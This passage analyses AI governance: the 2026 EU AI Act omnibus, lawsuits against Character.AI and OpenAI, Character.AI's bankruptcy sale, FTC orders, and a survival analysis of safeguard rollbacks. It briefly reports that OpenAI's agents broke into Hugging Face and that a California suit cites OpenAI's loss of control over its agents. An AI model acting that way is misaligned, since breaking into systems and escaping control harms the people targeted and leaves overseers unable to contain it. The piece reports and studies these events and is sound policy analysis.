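| 26 March | Parliament adopts its position | 569 for, 45 against, 23 abstentions |
| 7 May | Negotiators reach a political agreement | |
| 2 June | Two parliamentary committees approve it | 93 for, 4 against, 15 abstentions |
| 16 June | Parliament approves it | 423 for, 57 against, 174 abstentions |
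| 29 June | Council adopts it | |
| 8 July | The two institutions' presidents sign it | |
| 24 July | The EU publishes it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | |
| 27 July | It enters into force | |

The negotiators had expected to finish in late April but disagreed about AI in regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine civil society groups, says Germany and industry groups pressed hardest for an exception for machinery.

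### The Act before and after

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made these main changes:

| Provision | 2024 Act | After the omnibus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules, listed uses | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 | Postponed 16 months |
| High-risk rules, AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 | Postponed 12 months |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Postponed 4 months for those systems |
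| National sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision | By 2 August 2026 | By 2 August 2027 | Postponed 12 months |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies ensure a sufficient level | Companies take steps to support it, with no set level | Weakened |
| Public register entry for a system in a listed area that its developer judges not to be high-risk | Includes the grounds and the countries of sale | Includes neither | Weakened |
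| AI in machinery | High-risk rules apply directly | Commission must add matching rules to machinery law by 2 August 2028 | Moved, outcome open |
| AI that only adds convenience or efficiency to a product | Unclear whether it is a "safety component" | Not one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety | Clarified, possibly narrowed |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 | New |
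| AI Office's supervision of AI systems | Systems whose maker also built the underlying model | Also covers companies in the same group, and very large platforms and search engines | Widened |

Some summaries get the dates wrong. The Council's press release gives the grace period for marking content as three months, but it runs for four, from 2 August to 2 December. The law firm Cooley says the deadline for high-risk systems used by public authorities was postponed from 2026 to 2030, but the 2024 Act already contained the 2030 date.

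A less noticed change lowers the maximum fines for "small mid-caps", companies too large to count as small or medium-sized but with fewer than 750 employees. For most violations, the Act sets a maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For small mid-caps, the maximum is now whichever is lower. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, it falls from €15 million to €3 million.

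The institutions also rejected parts of the Commission's plan. The Commission wanted to abolish the register entry for systems that developers judge not to be high-risk, which would have left the public with no way of knowing that these systems existed. It also wanted to let developers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, more freely when looking for bias. The final law allows this only where strictly necessary, though it extends the permission to many more companies.

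### The new bans and the AI Office

The two new bans came from Parliament, not the Commission, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reported that the bans followed a scandal over such images from Grok, xAI's chatbot. A developer breaks the law if it sells a system intended to make this material, or if its general image generator can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material and lacks reasonable safeguards. A business or public body that uses AI breaks the law only if it sets out to make such material.

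The bans have applied for three days as of 5 December 2026, so nobody can yet say how well they work. EDRi agrees that the harm is severe but worries that the ban on intimate images could lead companies to block lawful sexual content, health information and security research. It also objects that the EU already had a procedure for adding bans that involved more public consultation. The bans still strengthen the 2024 Act, because they protect people from something it didn't specifically prohibit.

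The AI Office, part of the Commission, is now solely responsible for supervising many systems that run on their maker's own general-purpose model, such as most leading chatbots. National authorities still supervise systems in some areas, including border control and the courts. For the systems it supervises, the office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and make the company's promises legally binding. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

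A single specialised office is probably better at supervising large AI companies than 27 national ones of varying size, but supervision then depends heavily on that office. A national regulator that suspects a violation can ask the AI Office to act, but may wait up to four months to hear whether it will. The Commission's evaluation unit for advanced models had only 36 staff when its main powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The new regulation requires the AI Office to have adequate resources but doesn't set a budget.

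### Adjustment or rollback

The Commission presented the omnibus as a repair. "Simplification is not deregulation," an official said at the launch, according to To Vima's *EU delays high risk AI rules to 2027 after tech pushback*. The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies* (2025) welcomed the proposal as "urgently needed relief", but 127 civil society groups and unions had warned in Amnesty International's *Joint statement* that the plans would be the "biggest rollback" of digital rights in the EU's history. EDRi's paper calls the final law "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply".

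The Commission's explanation fits the largest change, the 16-month delay for listed uses. The standards were late, and without them companies would have had to work out what the law required, at greater cost and with less certainty. National enforcement was late too. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for the Act, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

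Governments were partly to blame for the lack of preparation they then cited as a reason for delay. EDRi argues that the EU should have responded with guidance and more money for regulators. That might have helped enforcement, but it could hardly have produced finished standards by August 2026.

The lack of technical standards explains the other changes less well. A company doesn't need a standard to train its staff, or to write down why it thinks its system isn't high-risk. The regulation justifies these changes by the cost of compliance. That is a legitimate reason to change a law, but it means accepting less protection in return for lower costs.

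By postponing the high-risk rules, the omnibus also gives companies 16 more months to qualify for an exemption in the 2024 Act. Systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Under the old timetable, a hiring program first sold in March 2027 would have had to meet the rules from its first day. Now its developer can keep selling it to private employers after December 2027 without meeting them, as long as the design stays broadly the same. Later copies of the same model qualify if at least one copy reached the market before the deadline.

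How much the exemption matters depends on what counts as a significant change. Because developers update AI products often, many products may lose it within a year or two. But some developers will have a reason to rush a product out before the deadline and then avoid improving it.

The omnibus softened the duty on staff knowledge after it had applied for 540 days. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent website about the Act, claims that "nothing already in force was rolled back", which is nearly right except for this duty. Cooley thinks the substance of the duty remains. That seems generous, because a company could once break the law if its staff didn't know enough, whereas now it mostly has to show that it tried.

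"Rollback" is the more accurate word for the delays, the lower fines, and the changes to the staff duty and the register, because each leaves people with less protection than the 2024 Act provided for. The word fits the new bans and the AI Office's powers poorly. The omnibus also kept the core of the high-risk rules, whereas Colorado's lawmakers first postponed their act and then removed its main duties. If the European rules begin in December 2027, the EU will still have one of the world's strictest AI laws.

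### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act describes the duties of model developers only in general terms, so independent experts wrote a more detailed code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. About two dozen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The more than 180 signatories mentioned in some reports signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.

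Signing the code is voluntary, but Meta still has to obey the same articles of the Act as the signatories and must show in some other way that it does. The code therefore differs from the promises that companies made at the White House and in Seoul, because a company that leaves it is still bound by the law.

The safety chapter requires signatories to give the AI Office their safety framework and any updates to it. They may continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its severe risks acceptable. Anthropic was already bound by this in February 2026, when it dropped its own promise to pause. However, each company largely defines which risks are acceptable, so the code is weaker than the promise Anthropic dropped.

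The omnibus left the text of the Act's model duties unchanged. It did remove the Commission's option to give the code general validity across the EU through a further legal act. This removed a possible way to strengthen the code later, but no protection that already applied.

It is harder to tell whether companies comply in practice. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with €10 billion in turnover, 3% is €300 million, while California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

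The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these had affected the EU and what they had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission isn't known to have fined any model developer yet.

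That record is thin, but the Commission has had its powers for only four months and began using them within three weeks. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, safety groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament raise the longer-term problem that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about their own models. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

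### How hard an EU law is to change

The Commission had to propose the amendment to the Act, and then Parliament and the Council both had to approve it. Approval in the Council normally requires at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the EU's population. Three other bodies, including the European Central Bank, gave only opinions, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

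The omnibus took 222 days from proposal to the Council's final vote, 231 days to signature and 250 days to entry into force. The original Act took 1,149 days from proposal to signature, about five times as long. The EU can move faster when it changes only dates. In 2025 it took 47 days to postpone rules on how companies report on sustainability.

Having three institutions involved protected the Act less than one might expect, because all three wanted a delay. Opponents of the delay could have blocked it without winning a vote, by holding up the negotiations until 2 August, when the original rules would have applied automatically. They couldn't gather enough support to do so. The deadline probably strengthened Parliament's position, since supporters of the delay needed an agreement by then and Parliament wanted it to include the new bans.

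A duty was more likely to survive intact if it had already begun to apply. The EU weakened one of the duties that already bound companies in November 2025, left those on model developers unchanged, and added to the list of bans. It postponed or narrowed many of the duties that hadn't yet begun to apply. This fits the idea that costly duties are most vulnerable before they apply, although model developers may also have objected less to their duties because the Commission couldn't yet fine them.

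The same institutions could postpone the high-risk rules again. If a second delay took as long to pass as the omnibus, the Commission would have to propose it by about 27 March 2027 for it to enter into force before the rules begin on 2 December 2027. So far, officials are preparing to apply the rules. The Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a draft form in which some users of high-risk systems will have to describe how a system could affect people's rights.

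## Court rulings, settlements and enforcement orders

Lawsuits also produce AI safeguards. An AI company sued by a family, a state or a regulator may change its product because a judge orders it to, because it agrees to in a settlement, or because it wants to look responsible while the case continues. Most of the best-known American cases have settled or are still going, so few of these safeguards come from a judge's ruling about who was right.

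### Who can undo each outcome

A court that rules against a company can award damages for past harm or issue an injunction. Damages may make other companies more careful, but only an injunction sets a rule for future conduct.

The two sides often settle instead. A private settlement is a contract, and the parties usually keep it secret. Once a federal judge dismisses the case, the court normally can't enforce the settlement unless the judge kept that power.

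A consent judgment also starts as a settlement, but both sides ask a judge to make it a court order. A group of states and the company they had sued did this in a children's privacy case unrelated to AI. In a joint motion posted by the Oregon Department of Justice (2026), they argued that the terms were fair, directly addressed the alleged violations and came out of more than two years of talks. To loosen such an order over the other side's objection, a company generally has to show that the facts or the law have changed significantly, under a standard the Supreme Court set in 1992.

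| Safeguard | Who can undo it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction after a ruling | A higher court, or the judge who issued it | An appeal, or a request based on changed facts or law |
| Consent judgment | The judge | A similar request, which is easier if both sides agree |
| Order the FTC issued itself | The commission | A vote to reopen it |
| Signed agreement with a state attorney general | The attorney general and the company | They amend it, or the attorney general stops enforcing it |
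| Private settlement | The parties | They agree to change it, often in secret |
| Product change made during a lawsuit | The company | It changes the product back |

### Character.AI and the Garcia case

Character.AI runs a platform where people chat with AI characters, many made by other users. Megan Garcia sued the company in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after a long relationship with the platform's chatbots. She alleged that the company lacked proper safeguards and didn't respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had rehired them.

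On the day Garcia sued, Character.AI announced changes to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead. She declined at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, and she allowed Garcia to argue that the app was a defective product.

Character.AI announced the largest change on 29 October 2025, when it said it would end "open-ended" chats for users under 18 and introduce age checks (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The ban took full effect on 25 November.

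A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The companies did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The judge dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

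Character.AI's ban had been in effect for 43 days when the settlement became public. As far as outsiders can tell, the ban is the most important safeguard to come out of the case, and it is a company policy that Character.AI could have dropped at any time. The settlement may also require the ban, but only the parties would know. By settling, they also gave up the chance for an appeal court to rule on whether chatbot makers are liable for this kind of harm, so the judge's May 2025 decision remains a preliminary one that other judges can follow or ignore.

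Garcia's lawsuit probably contributed a lot to the ban, but it wasn't the only pressure on the company. In a statement that Boyle quotes, Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators. In the seven weeks before the announcement, the FTC demanded information from seven chatbot companies about child safety, California enacted a law on companion chatbots, and two US senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Meta has also barred minors from its AI chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*, so pressure on the whole industry is part of the explanation.

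It is also unclear how well the ban works. A year after it began, Character.AI still had about 2.1 million US accounts registered to minors, but teenagers could keep using other parts of the platform, so this doesn't show that the ban failed. Its main weakness would be minors who successfully pose as adults, and they can't be identified from registered ages.

### OpenAI and the Raine case

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied that its product was responsible for his death, and Nolan described the suit as ongoing in January 2026.

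OpenAI launched parental controls 34 days after the Raines sued. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can limit when the teenager uses ChatGPT, and OpenAI may alert them to signs of acute distress. The company also started work on a system that estimates a user's age and gives likely minors a more restricted version.

Seven weeks after the Raines sued OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would relax some of its mental-health restrictions for adults. He said that new tools made this safe. He may have been right, and the restrictions had annoyed many users who didn't need them. But OpenAI didn't need the agreement of a judge or the Raines to loosen a safeguard it had only recently tightened.

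### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after looking for a buyer for more than a year. A bank approached about 28 possible buyers and got one unworkable proposal, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*. The feedback was that the product was impressive but the "litigation and regulatory overhang" was too great. The lawsuits that helped produce the company's safeguards also made it harder for the company to stay in business and maintain them, though it had other financial problems.

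Character.AI asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). American bankruptcy law allows this because buyers pay more for a business if they don't inherit its debts, and the money goes to its creditors. It works less well for safeguards, because the seller's promises stay with the seller when the product is sold.

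In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone taking over Character.AI and its users' data. The standard sale contract that the company filed in November included none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

On 14 November Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm registered the day before, as the first bidder for its platform. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract they signed two days later. In it, Character.AI made promises about age checks, minors and users' consent, but these expire when the sale closes, and the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules after that. The contract also requires a court order that imposes no duties on the buyer without the buyer's agreement and clears it of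 liability for users' earlier conversations.

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). In their filing, they pointed out that Character.AI had promised in its privacy policy not to sell personal information for money, and they asked the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale.

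The court ordered an independent ombudsman to review the sale's effect on users' privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The judge also made Character.AI reveal who was behind the bidder, an investment firm called Octave Advisors, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, according to Character.AI's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Character.AI denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said users' information would move with the platform so they could keep their accounts, but the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The judge still has to approve the sale, after a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

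| Safeguard | Does it bind the buyer, as of 5 December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Ban on open-ended chat for under-18s | Not under the November contract. Character.AI says the buyer is committed to "high safety and privacy standards" |
| Character.AI's promises about age checks | No, they expire when the sale closes |
| Terms of the settlements with families | Unknown, because the terms are secret, but unlikely unless the buyer agrees to take them over |
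| Exclusion of minors' accounts and data | Yes, according to Character.AI's description of the deal |
| State laws on chatbots | Yes |

The settlements are unlikely to bind the buyer because they are contracts with Character.AI. A bankrupt company can usually reject a contract that both sides still have to perform, which leaves the other side with a claim for money. If a family had negotiated a permanent age limit, it might end up with a small payment instead.

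Excluding minors' accounts protects the conversations children have already had, which were the attorneys general's main concern. But it doesn't stop the new owner from letting minors open accounts and chat freely next year. Character.AI's wording covers "under-18 users", which may leave out people who used the platform as children and have since turned 18. The states wanted to protect those users' old chats too.

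State laws protect users more reliably here because they apply to whoever runs the chatbot. In their filing, the attorneys general argued that the platform "cannot be transferred without the safeguards" that such laws require, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. California's law on companion chatbots requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, remind minors to take breaks, and take steps to keep sexual content from them. Character.AI's own policy was stricter because it banned open-ended chat with minors, which the law doesn't. If the buyer drops that policy, young Californians will lose the protection of the ban.

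The judge could still refuse the sale or insist on conditions. The buyer might then withdraw, but Character.AI has named a backup bidder, so the judge has some room to be demanding.

State lawsuits may not fill the gap quickly. Kentucky was the first state to sue Character.AI, and it asked for a permanent injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Bankruptcy generally doesn't stop a government from enforcing consumer-protection law. But an injunction against Character.AI would achieve little if the company sold its platform, and Kentucky might have to bring a new case against the new owner.

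### Two FTC orders with different endings

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and that these were more likely in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. In one case, staff searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In December 2023 the FTC announced a settlement that banned the company from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the photos it had collected and any algorithms built from them.

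Because the FTC filed this settlement in federal court, the court is its source, and the commission couldn't end it by its own vote the way it ended its order against Rytr.

Rite Aid had stopped using the technology years before the settlement, so the ban mainly prevented a return to it. The ban should formally run until about 2029, but the company went bankrupt for the second time in May 2025 and closed its last stores that October, so the order applied to open stores for less than two years.

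The duty to delete may last longer than the ban, because a later commission can't restore deleted photos and algorithms. This is close to Lowande and Poznansky's argument that executive orders last longer when their results are hard to undo.

The FTC's order against Rytr lasted about one year, while FTC orders normally run for 20. It barred Rytr from selling a tool for generating customer reviews, because people could use the tool to fill websites with fake ones. Two of the five commissioners voted against the case in 2024. The White House's AI Action Plan later asked for a review of FTC orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". By the time the FTC set the Rytr order aside, its chairman was Andrew Ferguson, one of the two commissioners who had voted against the case.

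Ferguson had argued from the start that the FTC shouldn't punish a company for making a general tool just because some customers might misuse it. Under his leadership, the commission ended the order he had opposed but kept pursuing companies that made false claims about AI. In 2025 it finalised orders against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", and Workado, which had exaggerated how well it could detect AI-written text. The end of the earlier order matches Lewis's finding that opponents of agencies try again once they hold power.

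### OpenAI's promises to two states

A non-profit controlled OpenAI when the company decided to reorganise its ownership to raise money more easily. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it is based, had a say because they supervise charities. In September 2025 they wrote to OpenAI's board that the plan was "subject to review" and raised reports of suicides linked to chatbots, according to the law firm Kelley Drye.

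OpenAI completed the reorganisation on 28 October 2025, after making promises to both states. California put its terms in a signed memorandum, and Delaware in a statement that it did not object. The main ones were:

- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the for-profit company.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
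- The foundation's safety committee can require safeguards, and can stop the release of a model.
- The attorneys general get advance notice of major changes in how OpenAI is governed.

These promises are stronger than the voluntary commitments companies made at the White House because OpenAI made them to officials who can sue it. They also cover who makes decisions, so they won't go out of date as quickly as a rule about a particular test or computing threshold.

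These terms come from the states' executive branches, since no judge entered them as a court order. The two attorneys general could agree to relax them, and both hold elected offices that will pass to successors. The states have also already used their strongest leverage, the power to object to the reorganisation. If OpenAI wants to change a term in 2030, a future attorney general who opposes the change may have to go to court to stop it.

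Neither state is known to have released OpenAI from any of these terms. It is much harder to tell whether the safety committee uses its power. If OpenAI held back a model, the public might see only the late release, and not whether the committee ordered the delay or executives expected it to object.

### When courts remove safeguards

In September 2024 California enacted two laws against deceptive AI-made images, audio and video about elections. One banned people from distributing such material about candidates near an election, and the other required large online platforms to block or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement using an AI copy of her voice, sued the state's attorney general in *Kohls v. Bonta*.

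Judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law on 2 October 2024, 15 days after Governor Newsom signed it and about a month before the presidential election it was meant to protect. In August 2025 he struck down both laws. He found that the ban on distribution violated the right to free speech, partly because the state could have tried less restrictive measures. He also found that the platform law conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

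An old federal statute displaced this state AI law, even though Congress had refused to pass a new ban on such laws. Laws that restrict what people may say or what models may output are probably most at risk. xAI challenged Colorado's act on similar grounds.

Courts can remove protection faster and more widely than they create it. A ruling against one company usually protects only that company's users, whereas a ruling against a law ends the protection for everyone in the state. Some of what Mendez struck down may not have been worth keeping, since a law that punishes political parody also does harm. But the laws' supporters could have reversed a repeal by winning another vote, whereas after his ruling they would have had to win on appeal or write narrower laws.

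### What court records leave out

Court records are excellent evidence of dates, claims and orders, but poor evidence of what a company agreed to in private. In Garcia's case, for example, the public can read her allegations in detail but can't read the terms on which she dropped them.

Many settlements also pay money without changing what the company does. Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition database from photos it took from the internet, has made both kinds of settlement. In 2022 it settled a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, and accepted a permanent nationwide ban on selling access to most private businesses. In 2025 a federal judge approved a separate settlement with people whose photos it had used. They got a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at a valuation of $225 million, so they benefit financially if Clearview grows.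 The settlement put no new limits on the company's conduct, and more than twenty attorneys general had objected to this.

Court records also leave out pressure that never becomes a lawsuit. For example, California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) describes a January 2026 letter in which the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, demanded that xAI stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexual images of people without their consent. xAI had first restricted Grok's image tools a week before the letter, amid a public scandal, so the letter did not cause that restriction.

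California's suit against OpenAI, which Bonta filed on 16 November 2026, is still pending. In September 2025 he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response to the Raine case, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The new suit is mainly about other dangers, including OpenAI's loss of control over its agents. A judge could dismiss it or order OpenAI to contain its models better, or the two sides could settle, with or without conduct terms. OpenAI had paused some of its work and begun adding safeguards before Bonta sued, so even a strict order may partly require what the company was already doing. Under such an order, however, OpenAI would need a judge's permission to stop.

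## A count of rollbacks by source, and its limits

Of 25 safeguards adopted between July 2023 and October 2025, 14 had at least one rollback by 6 December 2026. The rate was slightly above half for executives, companies and legislatures alike. Whose safeguards look most durable depends on the age at which one compares them, the date from which one counts, and whether a postponement is a rollback.

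### The sample

To be included in the table, a safeguard had to be final, come from the United States, Britain, the European Union or a company, and require or promise particular conduct. This leaves out failed bills and purely advisory guides. The safeguard's adoption date had to be known at least to the month, and some record of its later history had to exist. The October 2025 cut-off gives every safeguard at least 400 days to fail. Each text can have at most two rows, or three for the much longer EU AI Act. The two California election laws that one judge struck down share a row.

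The 25 cases were chosen rather than randomly sampled, because nobody has a full list of AI safeguards to sample from. The percentages below therefore describe these cases, not AI safeguards in general.

One of the company rows concerns xAI, which committed in February 2025 to letting outside testers try to break its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give such testers unredacted versions of its publications, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

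The table dates laws and changes to them from the day they were signed. It lists only the first rollback of each safeguard, and a plus sign marks a safeguard that has not been rolled back.

| Source | Provision | Adopted | Applies from | First rollback | Age in days | On paper, 6 December 2026 | In practice, 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | Order 14110: developers report on powerful models | 30 Oct 2023 | Jan 2024 | Revoked 20 Jan 2025 | 448 | Gone | Stopped |
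| Executive | US institute tests models | 1 Nov 2023 | Aug 2024 | None | 1,131+ | Stands, renamed twice | Agreements continue, results unpublished |
| Executive | British institute tests models | 2 Nov 2023 | Same day | None | 1,130+ | Stands, renamed | Carried out |
| Executive | White House memo: agencies test risky AI | 28 Mar 2024 | 1 Dec 2024 | Postponed 3 Apr 2025 | 371 | Stands in a new memo | Unknown |
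| Executive | Same memo: agencies look for discrimination | 28 Mar 2024 | 1 Dec 2024 | Dropped 3 Apr 2025 | 371 | Gone | Unknown |
| Executive | FTC order against Rytr | 18 Dec 2024 | Same day | Set aside 22 Dec 2025 | 369 | Gone | Stopped |
| Executive | OpenAI's terms with two states: safety committee can stop a release | 28 Oct 2025 | Same day | None | 404+ | Stands | Unknown |
| Company | White House pledge: outsiders test models | 21 Jul 2023 | Same day | None | 1,234+ | Stands, perhaps partly lapsed | Leading companies mostly keep it |
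| Company | Anthropic: pause if safeguards lag | 19 Sep 2023 | Same day | Dropped 24 Feb 2026 | 889 | Narrower promise | Paused by choice, Nov 2026 |
| Company | Anthropic: test at least every three months | 19 Sep 2023 | Same day | Weakened 15 Oct 2024 | 392 | Gone | Tests continue |
| Company | OpenAI: track persuasion as a danger | 18 Dec 2023 | Same day | Dropped 15 Apr 2025 | 484 | Gone | Rules for users instead |
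| Company | Google DeepMind: safeguards whatever rivals do | 17 May 2024 | Same day | Made conditional 4 Feb 2025 | 263 | Weaker | Unknown |
| Company | Seoul pledge: stop if risks exceed the company's limits | 21 May 2024 | Same day | None | 929+ | Stands | Doubtful, since signers have added exceptions |
| Company | xAI: outsiders test safeguards | Feb 2025 | Same day | Weakened Aug 2025 | About 180 | Weaker | Unknown |
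| Company | Character.AI: no open-ended chat for minors | 29 Oct 2025 | 25 Nov 2025 | None | 403+ | Stands, sale pending | In force |
| Legislature | Colorado: take care to prevent discrimination | 17 May 2024 | Never | Postponed 28 Aug 2025, later dropped | 468 | Gone | Never began |
| Legislature | Colorado: offer human review | 17 May 2024 | 1 Jan 2027, originally 1 Feb 2026 | Postponed 28 Aug 2025 | 468 | Carried over, changed | Not begun |
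| Legislature | EU: high-risk rules for listed uses | 13 Jun 2024 | 2 Dec 2027, originally 2 Aug 2026 | Postponed 8 Jul 2026 | 755 | Stands | Not begun |
| Legislature | EU: staff must understand AI | 13 Jun 2024 | 2 Feb 2025 | Weakened 8 Jul 2026 | 755 | Weaker | Unknown |
| Legislature | EU: duties of model developers | 13 Jun 2024 | 2 Aug 2025 | None | 906+ | Stands | Regulator asking questions |
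| Legislature | California: no deceptive election deepfakes | 17 Sep 2024 | Same day | Blocked 2 Oct 2024 | 15 | Struck down | Stopped |
| Legislature | US: no publishing fake intimate images | 19 May 2025 | Same day | None | 566+ | Stands | At least one conviction |
| Legislature | Texas: no deliberate abuses of AI | 22 Jun 2025 | 1 Jan 2026 | None | 532+ | Stands | No known penalties |
| Legislature | California: publish and follow a safety framework | 29 Sep 2025 | 1 Jan 2026 | None | 433+ | Stands | Frameworks published, no known penalties |
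| Court | Rite Aid: no facial recognition | Dec 2023 | Same day | None | About 1,080+ | Stands until about 2029 | No stores left |

The last column has too many unknowns to support a ranking: six of its 25 entries. It does show that written rules can be a poor guide to practice, both when they remain and when they are dropped. The Rite Aid order binds a company that has no open stores, and Anthropic paused releases nine months after it dropped the promise that might have required a pause.

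### Estimating survival

Counting how many safeguards still stand treats one that is 400 days old like one that is 1,200 days old. The usual way to handle safeguards that are still standing, the censored cases, is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain using cancer patients. It estimates S(t), the chance of surviving past age t:

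S(t) = the product, over every age up to t at which something ended, of (1 − d/n)

Here d is the number of safeguards that ended at that age, and n is the number still at risk just before it. "Ending" here means a first rollback. A safeguard still in place counts towards n up to its present age, then drops out without counting as a failure.

The eight company rows work out like this:

| Age in days | At risk (n) | Rolled back (d) | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
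|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 180 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 87.5% |
| 263 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 75.0% |
| 392 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 62.5% |
| 484 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 46.9% |
| 889 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 31.3% |

The value of n falls by two between the third and fourth lines. One is the promise Anthropic weakened after 392 days. The other is Character.AI's ban, which is only 403 days old, so nobody knows yet whether it will last 484 days.

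The same method gives executive safeguards a 38% chance of lasting 900 days without a rollback, and legislative ones 21%. Legislative safeguards have the lowest chance of any source, which is surprising given how many people have to agree before a law changes. But their estimate falls from 63% to 21% in a single step at 755 days, when one EU regulation weakened or postponed two of the three provisions still at risk. Clark and colleagues warn that the end of a survival curve is often hard to interpret because so few cases remain, and suggest cutting the curve off earlier.

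Courts supply only one row, so they have no curve.

### Comparing at equal ages

California's SB 53 has applied for 339 days, which is too short a time to show that it is more durable than Executive Order 14110. The order was also still in force at 339 days, on 3 October 2024. A new president revoked it 109 days later.

Within 339 days of adoption, none of the seven executive safeguards had been rolled back, compared with two of the eight company safeguards and one of the nine legislative ones. Within 400 days, three executive safeguards, three company safeguards and one legislative safeguard had been rolled back. Executive safeguards therefore went from the lowest rollback rate to the highest in about two months.

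A record without failures therefore proves little when it is short and covers few cases. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), written for surgeons who report operations without complications, explains how little. If each case has a risk p of failing, and the cases are independent, the chance that none of n cases fails is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

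p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/n for more than about 30 cases. With fewer cases, 3/n is too high, so the full formula is better.

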